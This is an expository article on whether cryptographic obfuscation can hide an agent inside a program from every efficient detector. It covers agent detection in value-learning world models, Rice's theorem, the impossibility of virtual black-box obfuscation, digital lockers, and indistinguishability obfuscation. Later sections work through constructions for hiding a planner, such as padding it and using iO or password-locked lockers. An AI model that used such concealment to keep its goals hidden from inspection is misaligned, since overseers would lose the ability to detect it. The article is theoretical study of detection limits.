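# Can cryptography hide an agent from every efficient detector?

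## What does it mean to look for an agent inside a program?

Agent detection is the problem of deciding whether a program contains an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on some goal. A chess engine that searches for winning moves is an agent, but a clock is not. The problem arises in value learning, which tries to build machines that infer what people want from evidence about them. Cryptography is relevant because programmers can disguise or encrypt a program so that an outsider with its full text still cannot tell what it computes.

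### Finding people in a world model

A value-learning system may store its knowledge of people in a world model, a program that predicts the system's observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining a machine's goals in terms of such a model. The machine infers the model from its past actions and observations. It then computes utility, a score for how well things are going, from the model's state instead of from its raw observations. In Hibbard's examples, this removes the machine's incentive to tamper with its own sensors.

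But designers must write the utility function before the model exists, so they can supply only specifications, such as a name and address or a set of photographs, and hope that something in the learned model matches. Hibbard assumed that matching algorithms would be available, and noted that a specification may match nothing, in which case the machine fails or goes on learning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) later put the learning into a separate first stage, a system that builds the model but takes no actions in the world.

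*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, includes an explicit search for agents. While the world model trains, a component called the "Agentometer" looks for agents in it, and a recognition program picks out one particular human, the operator. Together they produce a probability distribution over the operator's policy, the rule that turns the operator's observations into actions. A "Utiliscope" converts that into a distribution over what the operator values. The designers attach the part that searches for actions only after these steps.

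The proposal needs a measure of how agent-like a policy is. For a candidate utility function, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random would do better by that function. In base 2, a policy scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 would beat it. The Utiliscope favours simple utility functions that give the operator a high score. Thermometers, chess programs and evolution might all have simpler goals and higher scores than the operator, so the recognition program has to be very robust. More fundamentally, the scoring needs a list of the computations inside the world model, and by the proposal's own account it is unclear, even in principle, how to extract one from a neural network.

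Without the application, the task is to decide whether a program contains an agent. A detector is a function D from programs to {0, 1}, where D(P) = 1 means "P contains an agent". Some detectors also receive other inputs, but this version is enough to state the main results.

### Code and behaviour

A program moves along a row of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with food on square 3. It receives the number of its current square and returns left, right or stay. One such program, a planner, lists all 27 sequences of three moves, works out where each would lead, adds up the distances from the food after each move, and returns the first move of the sequence with the smallest total. From square 1 the best sequence is right, right, stay, so the planner returns right. Another program is a lookup table with seven entries: right for squares 0, 1 and 2, stay for 3, and left for 4, 5 and 6. The two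 programs make the same move on every square.

A behaviour-based detector uses only a program's inputs and outputs, so it must give the planner and the table the same answer. A code-based detector examines how a program is written or how it runs inside, so it can tell them apart. The difference matters to a programmer, who has to change one number in the planner but three entries in the table if the food moves to square 5.

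Whether the table counts as an agent depends on the definition. Under the definition given at the start, it isn't one, because nothing in its operation depends on where a move leads. The score in *Finding Goals in the World Model* depends only on the policy, so it rates both programs equally. That proposal still needs a code-based step, because a person represented inside a world model has no separate input and output channel. The detector has to find the candidate in the model's workings before it can score the candidate's behaviour.

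### Rice's theorem

Computability theory limits what any detector can do. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm correctly decides a nontrivial semantic property for every program. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, shows that such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a detector D correctly sorts all programs into those that behave like the planner and those that do not. To learn whether a program M halts on input w, we could give D a new program that first runs M on w and, if that run ends, behaves like the planner. D accepts the new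 program exactly when M halts on w, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with an environment by treating the whole interaction history as a function's output.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but leaves open whether someone can settle the matter for a particular one, as Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. It also covers only semantic properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. If being intelligent includes answering within a reasonable time, then a drastically slowed copy of an intelligent program computes the same function without being intelligent, so the theorem does not apply to intelligence. Fox uses this point against Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that intelligence is undecidable.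 However, a property the theorem does not cover may still be undecidable.

Rice's theorem has two further gaps that matter more for detecting agents. It concerns only perfect detectors, so it doesn't rule out one that errs on one program in a million or sometimes answers "don't know". Its proof also relies on programs that may run forever. If a world model takes inputs of fixed length and always returns a prediction within a fixed number of steps, an examiner can in principle find the answer by running it on every input. For 300-bit inputs, that would take 2^300 runs, or about 10^90, which is far too many to carry out.

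### What an efficient detector can tell apart

Cryptographers judge whether a computation is feasible relative to a security parameter, written λ, which sets the length of a scheme's keys. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. "Efficient" means polynomial time with access to random coin flips, on an ordinary computer unless the text names a quantum one. Trying every λ-bit key takes 2^λ attempts, which is not efficient. In *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek estimated the cost of large computations at 2018 cloud-computing rates: 2^50 clock cycles cost about $3.50, 2^75 about $130 million, and 2^92 about $20 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States. The definition of efficiency is crude, since it includes an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps on an input of length n. It is convenient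 mainly because repeating an efficient procedure a polynomial number of times is still efficient.

An efficient attack can also succeed by luck, so the theory needs a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. A function f(λ) is negligible if p(λ)·f(λ) tends to zero for every polynomial p. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ^5 is not. At λ = 128, 1/λ^5 is about one in 34 billion. An attacker who makes λ^5 independent attempts, a polynomial number, each with that chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability about 63%. If each attempt instead has a 1/2^128 chance, the probability that any of them succeeds is below 1/2^92.

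With these terms one can say when two sources of programs look alike. Let X be a distribution over programs that contain agents and Y a distribution over programs that do not. The advantage of a detector D is

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|.

If D outputs "agent" for 62% of programs from X and 50% of programs from Y, its advantage is 0.12. If a fair coin toss decides whether D receives a program from X or from Y, D identifies the source correctly 56% of the time. Barak's lecture notes define two distributions as (T, ε)-indistinguishable if no procedure of at most T operations has an advantage greater than ε. The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient procedure has only negligible advantage.

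How hard it is to find an agent inside a program depends on whether the detector can read the code or only query the program. Rosulek compares two programs that take a guess as input. One draws a fresh random λ-bit string at each query and returns "true" if the guess matches it, while the other always returns "false". A caller who makes q queries has an advantage of at most q/2^λ in telling them apart. For a billion queries at λ = 128, that is below 10^-29. Anyone who can read the code can tell them apart immediately. Hiding an agent from a detector that reads the code is therefore much harder than hiding it from one that only observes behaviour.

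Claims that no efficient procedure can do something nearly always depend on unproven assumptions. Barak, for example, presents it as a conjecture that encryption can be secure when the message is longer than the key. No such encryption would exist if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof of the conjecture would therefore prove that P does not equal NP, which is still an open question.

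### Three claims about failure

The statement that detectors fail can mean three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that any given detector fails on some program. A detector that looks for loops simulating future positions will miss a planner whose programmer wrote out every step by hand. The detector's owner can patch it, but the new version will fail on another program. Such failures may be so rare that nobody ever encounters one.

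A stronger claim is that a detector fails on typical programs from some distribution. If a community of programmers avoids loops, the loop-finding detector fails on their programs, though a different detector may still do well on them.

Hiding an agent from every efficient detector requires fixing the distributions before the detector is chosen. In cryptographic terms, there must be a single pair of distributions, one with agents and one without, that every efficient detector has only negligible advantage in telling apart. Patching a detector does not help, because the patched version is another efficient detector, so the claim already covers it.

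A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes on it. It is hard on average, for a given distribution of inputs, if every efficient algorithm errs with noticeable probability on inputs drawn from that distribution. Nobody has shown that worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness, and *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys several results that rule out the most natural ways of proving it. A proof that agent detection is NP-hard would therefore not, by itself, give anyone a way to hide an agent.

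Somebody also has to be able to sample from the distribution. Levin proved that there is a single distribution under which every NP problem that is hard in the worst case is also hard on average. But nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently, so a programmer could not use it to hide an agent.

### Why one fixed program is never hard

For any single program, an efficient and perfectly accurate detector exists. If one detector always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them is right about that program. Similarly, for any finite list of programs, there is a detector that looks up the correct answers in a stored table. These detectors count as successes in complexity theory because a correct procedure only has to exist, even if nobody can identify it.

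Cryptographers have met this difficulty with hash functions. A hash function compresses long strings to short ones, so two strings must share an output, and designers want nobody to be able to find such a pair. But Rogaway (2007) observes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that there is always a short program that prints such a pair, with the pair "hardwired in". Cryptographers usually avoid this problem in formal definitions by treating the function as a random member of a large keyed family. The equivalent step for agents is to make claims about distributions of programs that grow with λ.

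Rogaway also offers a way to reason about one fixed object. A theorem can give an explicit procedure for turning any method of breaking a protocol into a method of finding collisions, so anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find collisions. This approach carries over less well to detection, because anyone can check a colliding pair, while a hard-coded "yes" about a world model gives its reader no reason to believe it.

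### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Behaviour is often easier to observe than structure, so it would help if behaviour revealed structure. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which came out of a 2024 research camp, defines agent-like behaviour as steering the world towards some outcome across a wide range of environments. Its working hypothesis is that an agent-like architecture has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that ranks those results.

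For any policy that performs well, there could be a lookup table that performs identically, so good performance doesn't prove that a program contains a planner. But tables grow exponentially with the length of the task. With ten possible observations at each step and twenty steps, a table needs more than 10^20 rows, while a planner's code barely has to grow. The write-up therefore proposes considering only policies below a certain description length. In the seven-square game the table is the shorter program, so this filter excludes tables only in larger environments. Another filter is to test policies in new environments, for which a finite table has no rows. Garrabrant's longer version of the question also counts an agent in the table's causal history.

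In simple environments, a program can also perform well without agent structure. For example, a program that follows the left wall always gets out of a maze without loops, without modeling the maze or planning. The hope is to find a function that takes a policy's running time, its shortfall from ideal performance and its description length, and returns a minimum degree of agent structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* does not call this a conjecture, because "structure" is not yet defined, and it acknowledges that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure.

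Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have since given a partial answer in *General agents need world models*. They proved that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to extract the model from the agent's policy, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. The result covers only one of the three parts, however. It shows that the policy contains the information but doesn't locate a separate component in the code, since a lookup table with the same policy would yield the same model.

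An exact yes to Garrabrant's question would mean that the programs with agent-like architecture are precisely those with some kind of agent-like behaviour. Having the architecture would then be a semantic property, and by Rice's theorem no detector could recognise it in every program. An approximate yes would establish only that the architecture is present, not how much work it takes to find. Programmers can deliberately try to make it harder to find with an obfuscator, a compiler that preserves a program's function but hides how the program computes it.

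## Does the impossibility of perfect obfuscation mean that agents can always be found?

Programmers have long disguised commercial software by scrambling its code. *Obfuscation* (2026) compares this practice to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break such disguises. Cryptographers wanted a compiler that scrambles a program so that its code provably reveals nothing beyond what running it reveals, a standard they named virtual black-box obfuscation. In 2001 seven researchers proved that no compiler can meet this standard for every program. The full proof is in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010). A designer of value-learning systems can't conclude from this result that a good enough detector can always find an agent, and the details of the proof show why.

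### What perfect obfuscation requires

An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a new program O(P). The new program must compute the same function as P, and it may be at most polynomially larger and slower. The security condition compares an attacker A, who reads O(P), with a simulator S, who sees no code and can only submit inputs to P and read the outputs. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S and a negligible function ε such that, for every program P,

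|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|).

The superscript P means that S can query P, and 1^|P|, a string of |P| ones, gives S the length of P. Suppose A is an agent detector that outputs "agent" for 62% of the obfuscated copies of P. Then some procedure S must output "agent" about 62% of the time using only queries to P. A code-based detector would then have no real advantage over a behaviour-based one.

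Both A and S output a single bit. If longer outputs were allowed, the definition would fail for a trivial reason: A could print O(P) itself, a working copy of the program, and S usually can't reconstruct one from a limited number of queries. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest version of the definition, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

### The lock and the tester

The proof starts with two random λ-bit strings, α and β, and two programs that contain them, a lock and a tester. The lock returns β on input α and a string of zeros on every other input. The tester takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. To ensure that it always stops, the tester returns 0 if the run exceeds a fixed polynomial number of steps.

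An attacker who holds obfuscated copies of both can feed the text of the obfuscated lock to the obfuscated tester without understanding either one. The lock still returns β on α, and the tester still checks for this, so the result is always 1. If the attacker has a blank instead of the lock, meaning a program that returns zeros on every input, the result is 0, except in the one case in 2^λ where β is all zeros. The attacker can therefore tell the lock from the blank almost perfectly, whatever the obfuscator did.

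A simulator doesn't have the lock's text to feed to the tester. It can submit guesses to the lock, but each guess equals α with probability 2^−λ. It can also write programs and submit them to the tester, but each program returns β on α with probability 2^−λ. An efficient simulator almost never succeeds either way, so it can't distinguish the lock from the blank.

The definition concerns one program, so the last step is to merge the lock and the tester. The merged program takes an extra input bit and acts as the lock if the bit is 0 and as the tester if it is 1. Anyone with a compiled copy can fix the bit at 0 to get a working lock and at 1 to get a working tester, then carry out the same attack. Merging them does not help the simulator, because querying the merged program is equivalent to querying the lock and the tester separately.

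### Evaluating gates on encrypted bits

This argument works for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit, which is a network of logic gates, accepts inputs of one fixed length, and a world model might too. The lock is then too large for the tester's input, because the attacker extracts both from the same compiled circuit, which makes the lock about as large as that whole circuit.

Barak and colleagues solve this with a tester that never receives the whole lock. This tester contains a secret encryption key and performs three operations. It returns encryptions of the bits of α on request. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns a fresh encryption of the result. Given λ encrypted bits, it returns α if they decrypt to β.

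Someone who holds the lock's circuit can now run it on α without knowing α. They request the encrypted bits of α and work through the circuit gate by gate, sending each gate's encrypted inputs to the tester and getting back the encrypted output. After the last gate they have an encryption of β, which they submit to the tester, and the tester returns α. They then run the circuit directly on α, and a nonzero output shows that the circuit is the lock and not a blank. The size of the circuit no longer matters, because the tester handles only a few encrypted bits at a time.

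A caller who can only query the lock has no gates to work through. The proof also has to show that the encryption stays secure even though the tester will operate on any encrypted bits a caller sends. This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The final theorem doesn't need to assume they exist, because any efficient obfuscator would supply one: turning a random lock into its obfuscated form would be easy, and undoing this would be hard. The attack therefore works against any efficient obfuscator.

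A stronger version adds a component that releases the program's own source code on input α. Anyone who can read the code of a program that computes the same function can then recover the original source, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. Queries do not even help a caller guess one particular bit of the source. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and a modified construction covers obfuscators whose output is occasionally wrong.

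### An illustration with agents

The following family of programs adapts the construction to agents. It is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Each program has its own random α, β and encryption key, and it has three modes. Mode 1 is the lock and mode 2 is the tester for circuits. Mode 3 takes a password and the number of a square in the seven-square game. In half of the family, mode 3 runs the planner and returns its move if the password is α, and returns "stay" otherwise. In the other half, mode 3 returns "stay" for every password.

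A behaviour-based detector can't distinguish the halves unless it finds α, so its advantage is negligible. A code-based detector can take any compiled version, extract the lock from mode 1, and evaluate it gate by gate with mode 2 until it obtains α. It then enters α and square 1 in mode 3. The answer "right" means the original program contained the planner, and "stay" means it didn't. This code-based detector is correct for every member of the family, however it is compiled.

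The detector determines only whether the program given to the compiler was an agent. If a compiler replaced the planner with the seven-entry lookup table, which isn't an agent, the detector would still output "agent". No compiler can hide the difference in behaviour between the two halves of the family.

### Why the hopeful inference fails

A programmer who wanted to hide an agent would leave out modes 1 and 2, so the detector could not obtain α. The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails on some program. Concluding that agents can always be found would require an efficient detector that succeeds on every program, or at least on every program that someone might use to hide an agent. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived and leave open whether obfuscation is possible for a restricted class that includes useful programs.

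A class of programs that can all be obfuscated can't consist of every program below some level of computing power, unless that level is very low. If factoring a certain kind of large integer is hard, then unobfuscatable programs exist even among threshold circuits of constant depth, which are shallow networks of gates that count how many of their inputs are 1. A class too weak to contain these circuits would also lack many of the programs that cryptographers need, so the class would have to be restricted by what its programs do.

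Virtual black-box obfuscation is also a stronger requirement than hiding an agent. It must protect every fact about the program that queries don't reveal, while the programmer only needs to protect the fact that the agent is present. In *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, Saxena and Wyseur (2008) separate "useful" leaks from "useless" ones based on the attacker's task. For any family of programs that queries can't even approximately reveal, they construct a task in which every obfuscation leaks useful information. But they also give an obfuscator for one such family that, under reasonable assumptions, is secure for a particular meaningful task. A leak therefore helps an agent detector only if it concerns the agent.

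Finally, the attack depends on the lock and the blank behaving differently on input α. The planner and the lookup table agree on every input, so no tester of this kind can tell them apart. The theorem does not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker standard that only requires hiding which of two equivalent programs went into the compiler.

### Does reading the code ever help?

For the agent family, reading the code reveals a fact about behaviour that querying the program can't. Whether this happens outside contrived families depends on how far Rice's theorem extends to efficient computation.

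Replacing "undecidable" with "infeasible" in Rice's theorem makes it false. Whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input is a nontrivial property of its behaviour, yet a single query can decide it without the code. Barak and colleagues therefore conjectured that if an efficient procedure can decide a property of behaviour from a circuit's code, an efficient procedure can also decide it from queries and the circuit's size. If this is true, reading the code saves a detector of agent-like behaviour at most a polynomial amount of work compared with querying. The conjecture doesn't cover properties that depend on more than behaviour, such as having a planner instead of a table.

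Assuming one-way functions exist, the same paper refutes a version of the conjecture in which the procedure only has to be correct on a promised set of programs. The counterexample is the family that releases its own source code, and the agent family above would also work. The original conjecture requires a correct answer for every circuit, but outside the family the detector's answer might depend on how the code is written, and then it wouldn't be deciding a property of behaviour.

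Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, call the original conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis and give evidence that it is hard to prove or disprove. A proof would imply that P does not equal NP. Circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1, is in NP. Solving it by queries alone takes about 2^n queries for a circuit with n-bit inputs, because the only accepted input could be anywhere. Under the hypothesis, reading the code couldn't make the problem feasible either, so it would be outside P.

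A refutation might lead to a new algorithm for circuit satisfiability. Suppose a detector efficiently decides some property from a program's code, and suppose some simple program f has a great many sensitive inputs, meaning that changing f's output on any one of them would reverse the verdict. To test whether a circuit C ever outputs 1, Impagliazzo and colleagues first apply a standard randomised procedure. If C accepts any input, this procedure turns it, with reasonable probability, into a circuit that accepts exactly one. They move that input to a random position and combine the circuit with f, so that the combination differs from f only on that input. If the detector gives different verdicts on f and the combination, C must accept some input. When f has exponentially many sensitive inputs, repeating the test yields circuits of subexponential size that solve circuit satisfiability.

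In 2017 this suggested that such counterexamples would be hard to find, because they would contradict a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so this is no longer a reason to expect difficulty. An algorithm for large general circuits would still go further than OpenAI's, which handles formulas of a restricted form. The refutation also offers no practical way to inspect programs. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

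How this applies to agents depends on how sharply one defines agent-like behaviour. Suppose a program counts as agent-like if it makes the right move in at least half of 2^n situations, and that right moves are easy to recognise. A program exactly at the threshold would stop being agent-like if any one of its right moves were spoiled. An efficient detector that was always correct would therefore yield small circuits for circuit satisfiability. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* extends work by Borchert and Stephan on counting properties, which are close to this definition and depend only on how many inputs a circuit accepts. Borchert and Stephan proved that every nontrivial counting property is at least as hard to decide as any problem in UP, the class of NP problems that never have more than one solution. A detector that may err near the threshold avoids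 these difficulties, but it doesn't need the program's code, because it can test the program on 2,500 randomly chosen situations and estimate the share of right moves to within about two percentage points, 95% of the time.

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, describe the original hypothesis as a major open problem, but they prove it for much weaker detectors. These detectors are circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, which can't compute parity, meaning whether a string has an odd number of ones. For each string y, one can write a program that computes the parity of y, then behaves like the planner if it is odd and always stays put if it is even. A detector that recognised the planner's behaviour from the code would reveal the parity of y, which such a circuit can't compute. By the same argument, these detectors can't decide any nontrivial property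 of behaviour from code. The argument doesn't apply to polynomial-time detectors, because they can compute the parity themselves.

### Attackers with extra information

Goldwasser and Kalai (2005) later extended the impossibility result from contrived programs to ordinary cryptographic ones by giving both the attacker and the simulator an additional string, the auxiliary input. Real attackers often have such information, because an obfuscated program is usually part of a larger system whose other messages they can see.

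Their result concerns functions with high pseudo-entropy. Roughly, on some set of inputs, the values of such a function appear to every efficient observer to contain more randomness than a short program could store. Examples include pseudorandom functions, which generate random-looking outputs from a short secret key, and many encryption programs. An agent that encrypts its messages could therefore fall into this class. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that no obfuscator can protect such functions if the auxiliary input may depend on the program, but they had to assume in the proof that a different class of functions can be obfuscated.

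*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) replaces that assumption with witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that only someone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. The auxiliary input is an encrypted bit. To solve its puzzle, an attacker must supply a program that reproduces the hidden function f on a chosen set of inputs and is no longer than O(f), the obfuscated version of f. An attacker who holds O(f) already has such a program and can read the bit. A simulator can collect the values by querying f, but can't compress them into a short enough program.

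The encrypted bit can be the answer to any yes-or-no question about f that querying f can't settle, including whether its program contains an agent. But this is a circular way to find agents, because someone who already knows the answer has to encrypt it for the detector.

Bitansky and colleagues also consider auxiliary input that depends only on the public family of programs, not on the one that the obfuscator received. Here the auxiliary input is another obfuscated program, which takes a circuit, runs it on a fixed set of inputs and applies a pseudorandom function with a hidden key to the results. An attacker can feed O(f) to it and obtain a string that no simulator can compute. The proof shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind, exists, then obfuscation that stays secure with such auxiliary input is impossible for every family with high enough pseudo-entropy. But the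 leaked string looks random and offers no evident help in finding an agent. The same results rule out obfuscation with a universal simulator, a single procedure that can imitate any attacker when given the attacker's code.

### Programs that obfuscators can hide

Virtual black-box obfuscation is possible for some narrow classes of functions. The simplest are those that a caller can learn completely by querying them. The planner's policy in the seven-square game takes seven queries to learn, so an obfuscator can output the seven-entry table, which reveals nothing beyond the answers to those queries. This meets the definition perfectly, but the table no longer contains the planner.

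Point functions are a more useful class. They return 1 on a secret string a and 0 on everything else, as a password check does. A natural way to obfuscate one is to store a hash of a instead of a itself. The program then hashes each input and compares the result with the stored value. Saxena and Wyseur credit Lynn and colleagues with a proof that point functions can be obfuscated if the hash function behaves like a truly random function, and Wee with a construction that doesn't need this assumption. When the hash function is treated as truly random, the simulator can give the attacker a random string in place of the stored hash. Whenever the attacker hashes a guess, the simulator submits the same guess to the point function, so it finds a whenever the attacker does. If a is a common English word, both will find it quickly, so the obfuscation still meets the definition even though the attacker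 learns the secret.

Recent work extends point-function obfuscation to quantum computers. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) derives it from subspace-hiding obfuscation, which hides which set of vectors a program tests for. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026) defines a version in which the obfuscator, attacker and simulator are all efficient quantum algorithms but the obfuscated program is classical data.

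Canetti and Dakdouk built obfuscators for point functions that return a long string instead of a single bit, for use in what they call digital lockers. The lock in the impossibility proof is a function of this type. An obfuscator can hide the lock when the attacker is given nothing else, and the attack works only because the attacker also gets the tester.

A digital locker can hide a dormant agent. Suppose one distribution consists of lockers that return the planner's source code when given a random 128-bit password, and another consists of lockers that return a clock's source code, padded to the same length. By the definition of virtual black-box obfuscation, a detector that reads the locker does only negligibly better than a simulator that can only try passwords, and the simulator almost certainly sees only zeros in both cases. If such lockers are secure, every efficient detector fails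 on this pair of distributions, so the impossibility of perfect obfuscation does not mean that agents can always be found. But this agent does nothing until someone supplies the password, and ordinary encryption would hide its source code just as well. To hide an agent that is already choosing actions, a programmer needs to disguise its code while keeping it executable.

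## What can indistinguishability obfuscation hide about an agent?

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, can disguise the code of an agent that is already choosing actions, but it hides only which of several equivalent programs the obfuscator received. Barak and colleagues proposed it in the same paper that ruled out virtual black-box obfuscation, and their impossibility proof does not apply to it. Cryptographers have since built candidate obfuscators whose security rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Whether such an obfuscator can hide a given agent depends mainly on whether some program that isn't an agent behaves exactly the same way.

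### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator O receives a circuit C and a security parameter λ. Like any obfuscator, it must preserve the function of C, and Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, also requires it to run in time polynomial in λ and the size of C. The security condition is specific to iO. For every efficient detector D there must be a negligible function ε such that, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function,

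|Pr[D(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ).

Virtual black-box obfuscation compares an obfuscated program with a black box, while iO compares two obfuscated programs. The iO guarantee doesn't apply if C₀ and C₁ differ on even one input. If they agree on every input, it holds even when D has the complete source of both, as the lecture slides *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2013) point out. Given an obfuscated copy of one of them, D still couldn't work out which one it came from.

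### A planner and a table with the same moves

The seven-square game provides such a pair. Each circuit takes the number of a square as three bits and returns a move as two bits. Three bits can also encode 7, which isn't a square, and the circuits must agree on that input too, so both return "stay". Suppose the planner compiles to a circuit of 3,000 gates and the lookup table to one of 40. The programmer adds 2,960 gates to the table's circuit, with their outputs connected to nothing. The two circuits now have the same size and compute the same function, so the inequality applies to them.

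Let p be the probability that D outputs "agent" on an obfuscated planner, and q the probability that it does so on an obfuscated table. D errs on a fraction 1 − p of the planners and a fraction q of the tables. Since q is at least p − ε,

(1 − p) + q ≥ 1 − ε.

An efficient detector that recognises 99% of obfuscated planners therefore also flags about 99% of obfuscated tables. Always answering "agent" misses no planners but flags every table, while tossing a coin gets half of each wrong. In both cases the two error rates add up to 1, and no efficient detector can get a noticeably lower total, even if it runs the program on inputs of its choice and records the value at every gate.

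If iO exists, this is the strongest of the three kinds of failure from the first section. The distributions of obfuscated planners and obfuscated tables are fixed before anyone chooses a detector, and a programmer can sample from both by running the compiler.

A table is a practical substitute for the planner only in small worlds. It needs over a million entries on a row of 2^20 squares, and nobody could write it down for a row of 2^300. A third program, a simple comparison rule, works on long rows too. It returns "right" if the agent's square has a lower number than the food's square, "left" if it has a higher number and "stay" if the numbers are equal. The planner makes the same moves on a row of any length, because heading straight for the food minimises every distance in its sum. The rule's gate count grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits in a square's number. It needs far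 fewer gates than the planner, which does arithmetic on such numbers for 27 sequences. The programmer can pad the rule to the planner's size, so iO hides the planner on the long row too.

The comparison rule is not an agent under the definition used here, because it never computes where a move leads. A broader definition might count it as a simple agent, since it contains the location of the food and heads there. In that case, this pair would no longer show anything about detection, and the programmer would need a different substitute.

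The two circuits must agree on every input, and nobody knows an efficient way to check this for arbitrary circuits. Jain and Jin attribute to this difficulty the fact that the security guarantees proved for known constructions weaken by a factor exponential in the input length. They also show how to avoid this loss when the two programs can be proved equivalent in a particular formal system for efficient reasoning. The planner and the comparison rule are probably such a pair, because the argument that the planner always heads for the food is short and elementary.

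### When no substitute exists

The argument works only if some circuit that isn't an agent computes the planner's function and fits within the padded size. Suppose there is no such circuit, because every circuit of at most a million gates that plays chess at grandmaster level must search ahead for good moves. Someone who receives an obfuscated chess program, and knows that the original had at most a million gates, can play against it and, if it plays at grandmaster level, conclude that the original was an agent. iO doesn't hide this, because no non-agent circuit within the size limit computes the same function.

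If the smallest non-agent with the same moves has ten million gates, the programmer can respond by padding the agent to that size before compiling it. The obfuscated program grows, but only polynomially. Padding becomes infeasible when the smallest non-agent is exponentially larger than the agent, as it would be if the only alternative were a table with 2^300 rows. Whether padding works therefore depends on how much larger the smallest non-agent is than the agent, not just on whether one exists.

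This is a quantitative version of Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposed excluding lookup tables by considering only policies with short descriptions. If every short program with a certain behaviour has agent architecture, a detector only needs to test the behaviour and check the program's length, so iO offers no protection against it. If some short program produces the behaviour without the architecture, iO hides which kind the programmer used. Failing to find such a program is much weaker evidence that none exists than a proof would be, because a proof would have to cover every circuit up to the given size, including circuits nobody has thought of.

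The closest thing to a proven case is a family of programs that Barak and colleagues constructed, in which anyone can recover the original source text from any equivalent program. If the source text includes a planner, anyone can recover the planner from every equivalent program, obfuscated or not. But recovering a planner shows only that the program contains the information describing it. The program itself may not work by planning, since an enormous lookup table for the same function would yield the same source text.

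At the other extreme, some agents have no influence on the output. For example, a program might predict the weather and also run the planner, but discard the planner's moves. Replacing the planner with the same number of idle gates always gives a circuit of the same size that computes the same function, so iO hides whether the original program contained the planner. The same applies to a simulated person in a world model if the simulation doesn't affect any prediction.

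### Best-possible obfuscation

iO is defined by comparing pairs of programs, so it isn't obvious how much it conceals about any single one. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) answers this by defining a standard that sounds stronger. An obfuscator O is best-possible if whatever can be learned efficiently from O(C₀) can also be learned efficiently from any other circuit C₁ of the same size and function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C₀)) and S(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable. So if O(C₀) leaks a fact, every other way of writing the program at that size leaks it too.

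Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that an efficient obfuscator O meets this standard exactly when it is an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO). If O is an iO, the simulator can obfuscate C₁ and run L on the result. By the definition of iO, L(O(C₁)) is indistinguishable from L(O(C₀)), as the standard requires. This direction needs O to be efficient because the simulator has to run it. Conversely, if O meets the standard, consider the learner that outputs the program it receives. The simulator's output on C₁ must then be indistinguishable from both O(C₀) and O(C₁), so these two can differ by at most twice the allowed error.

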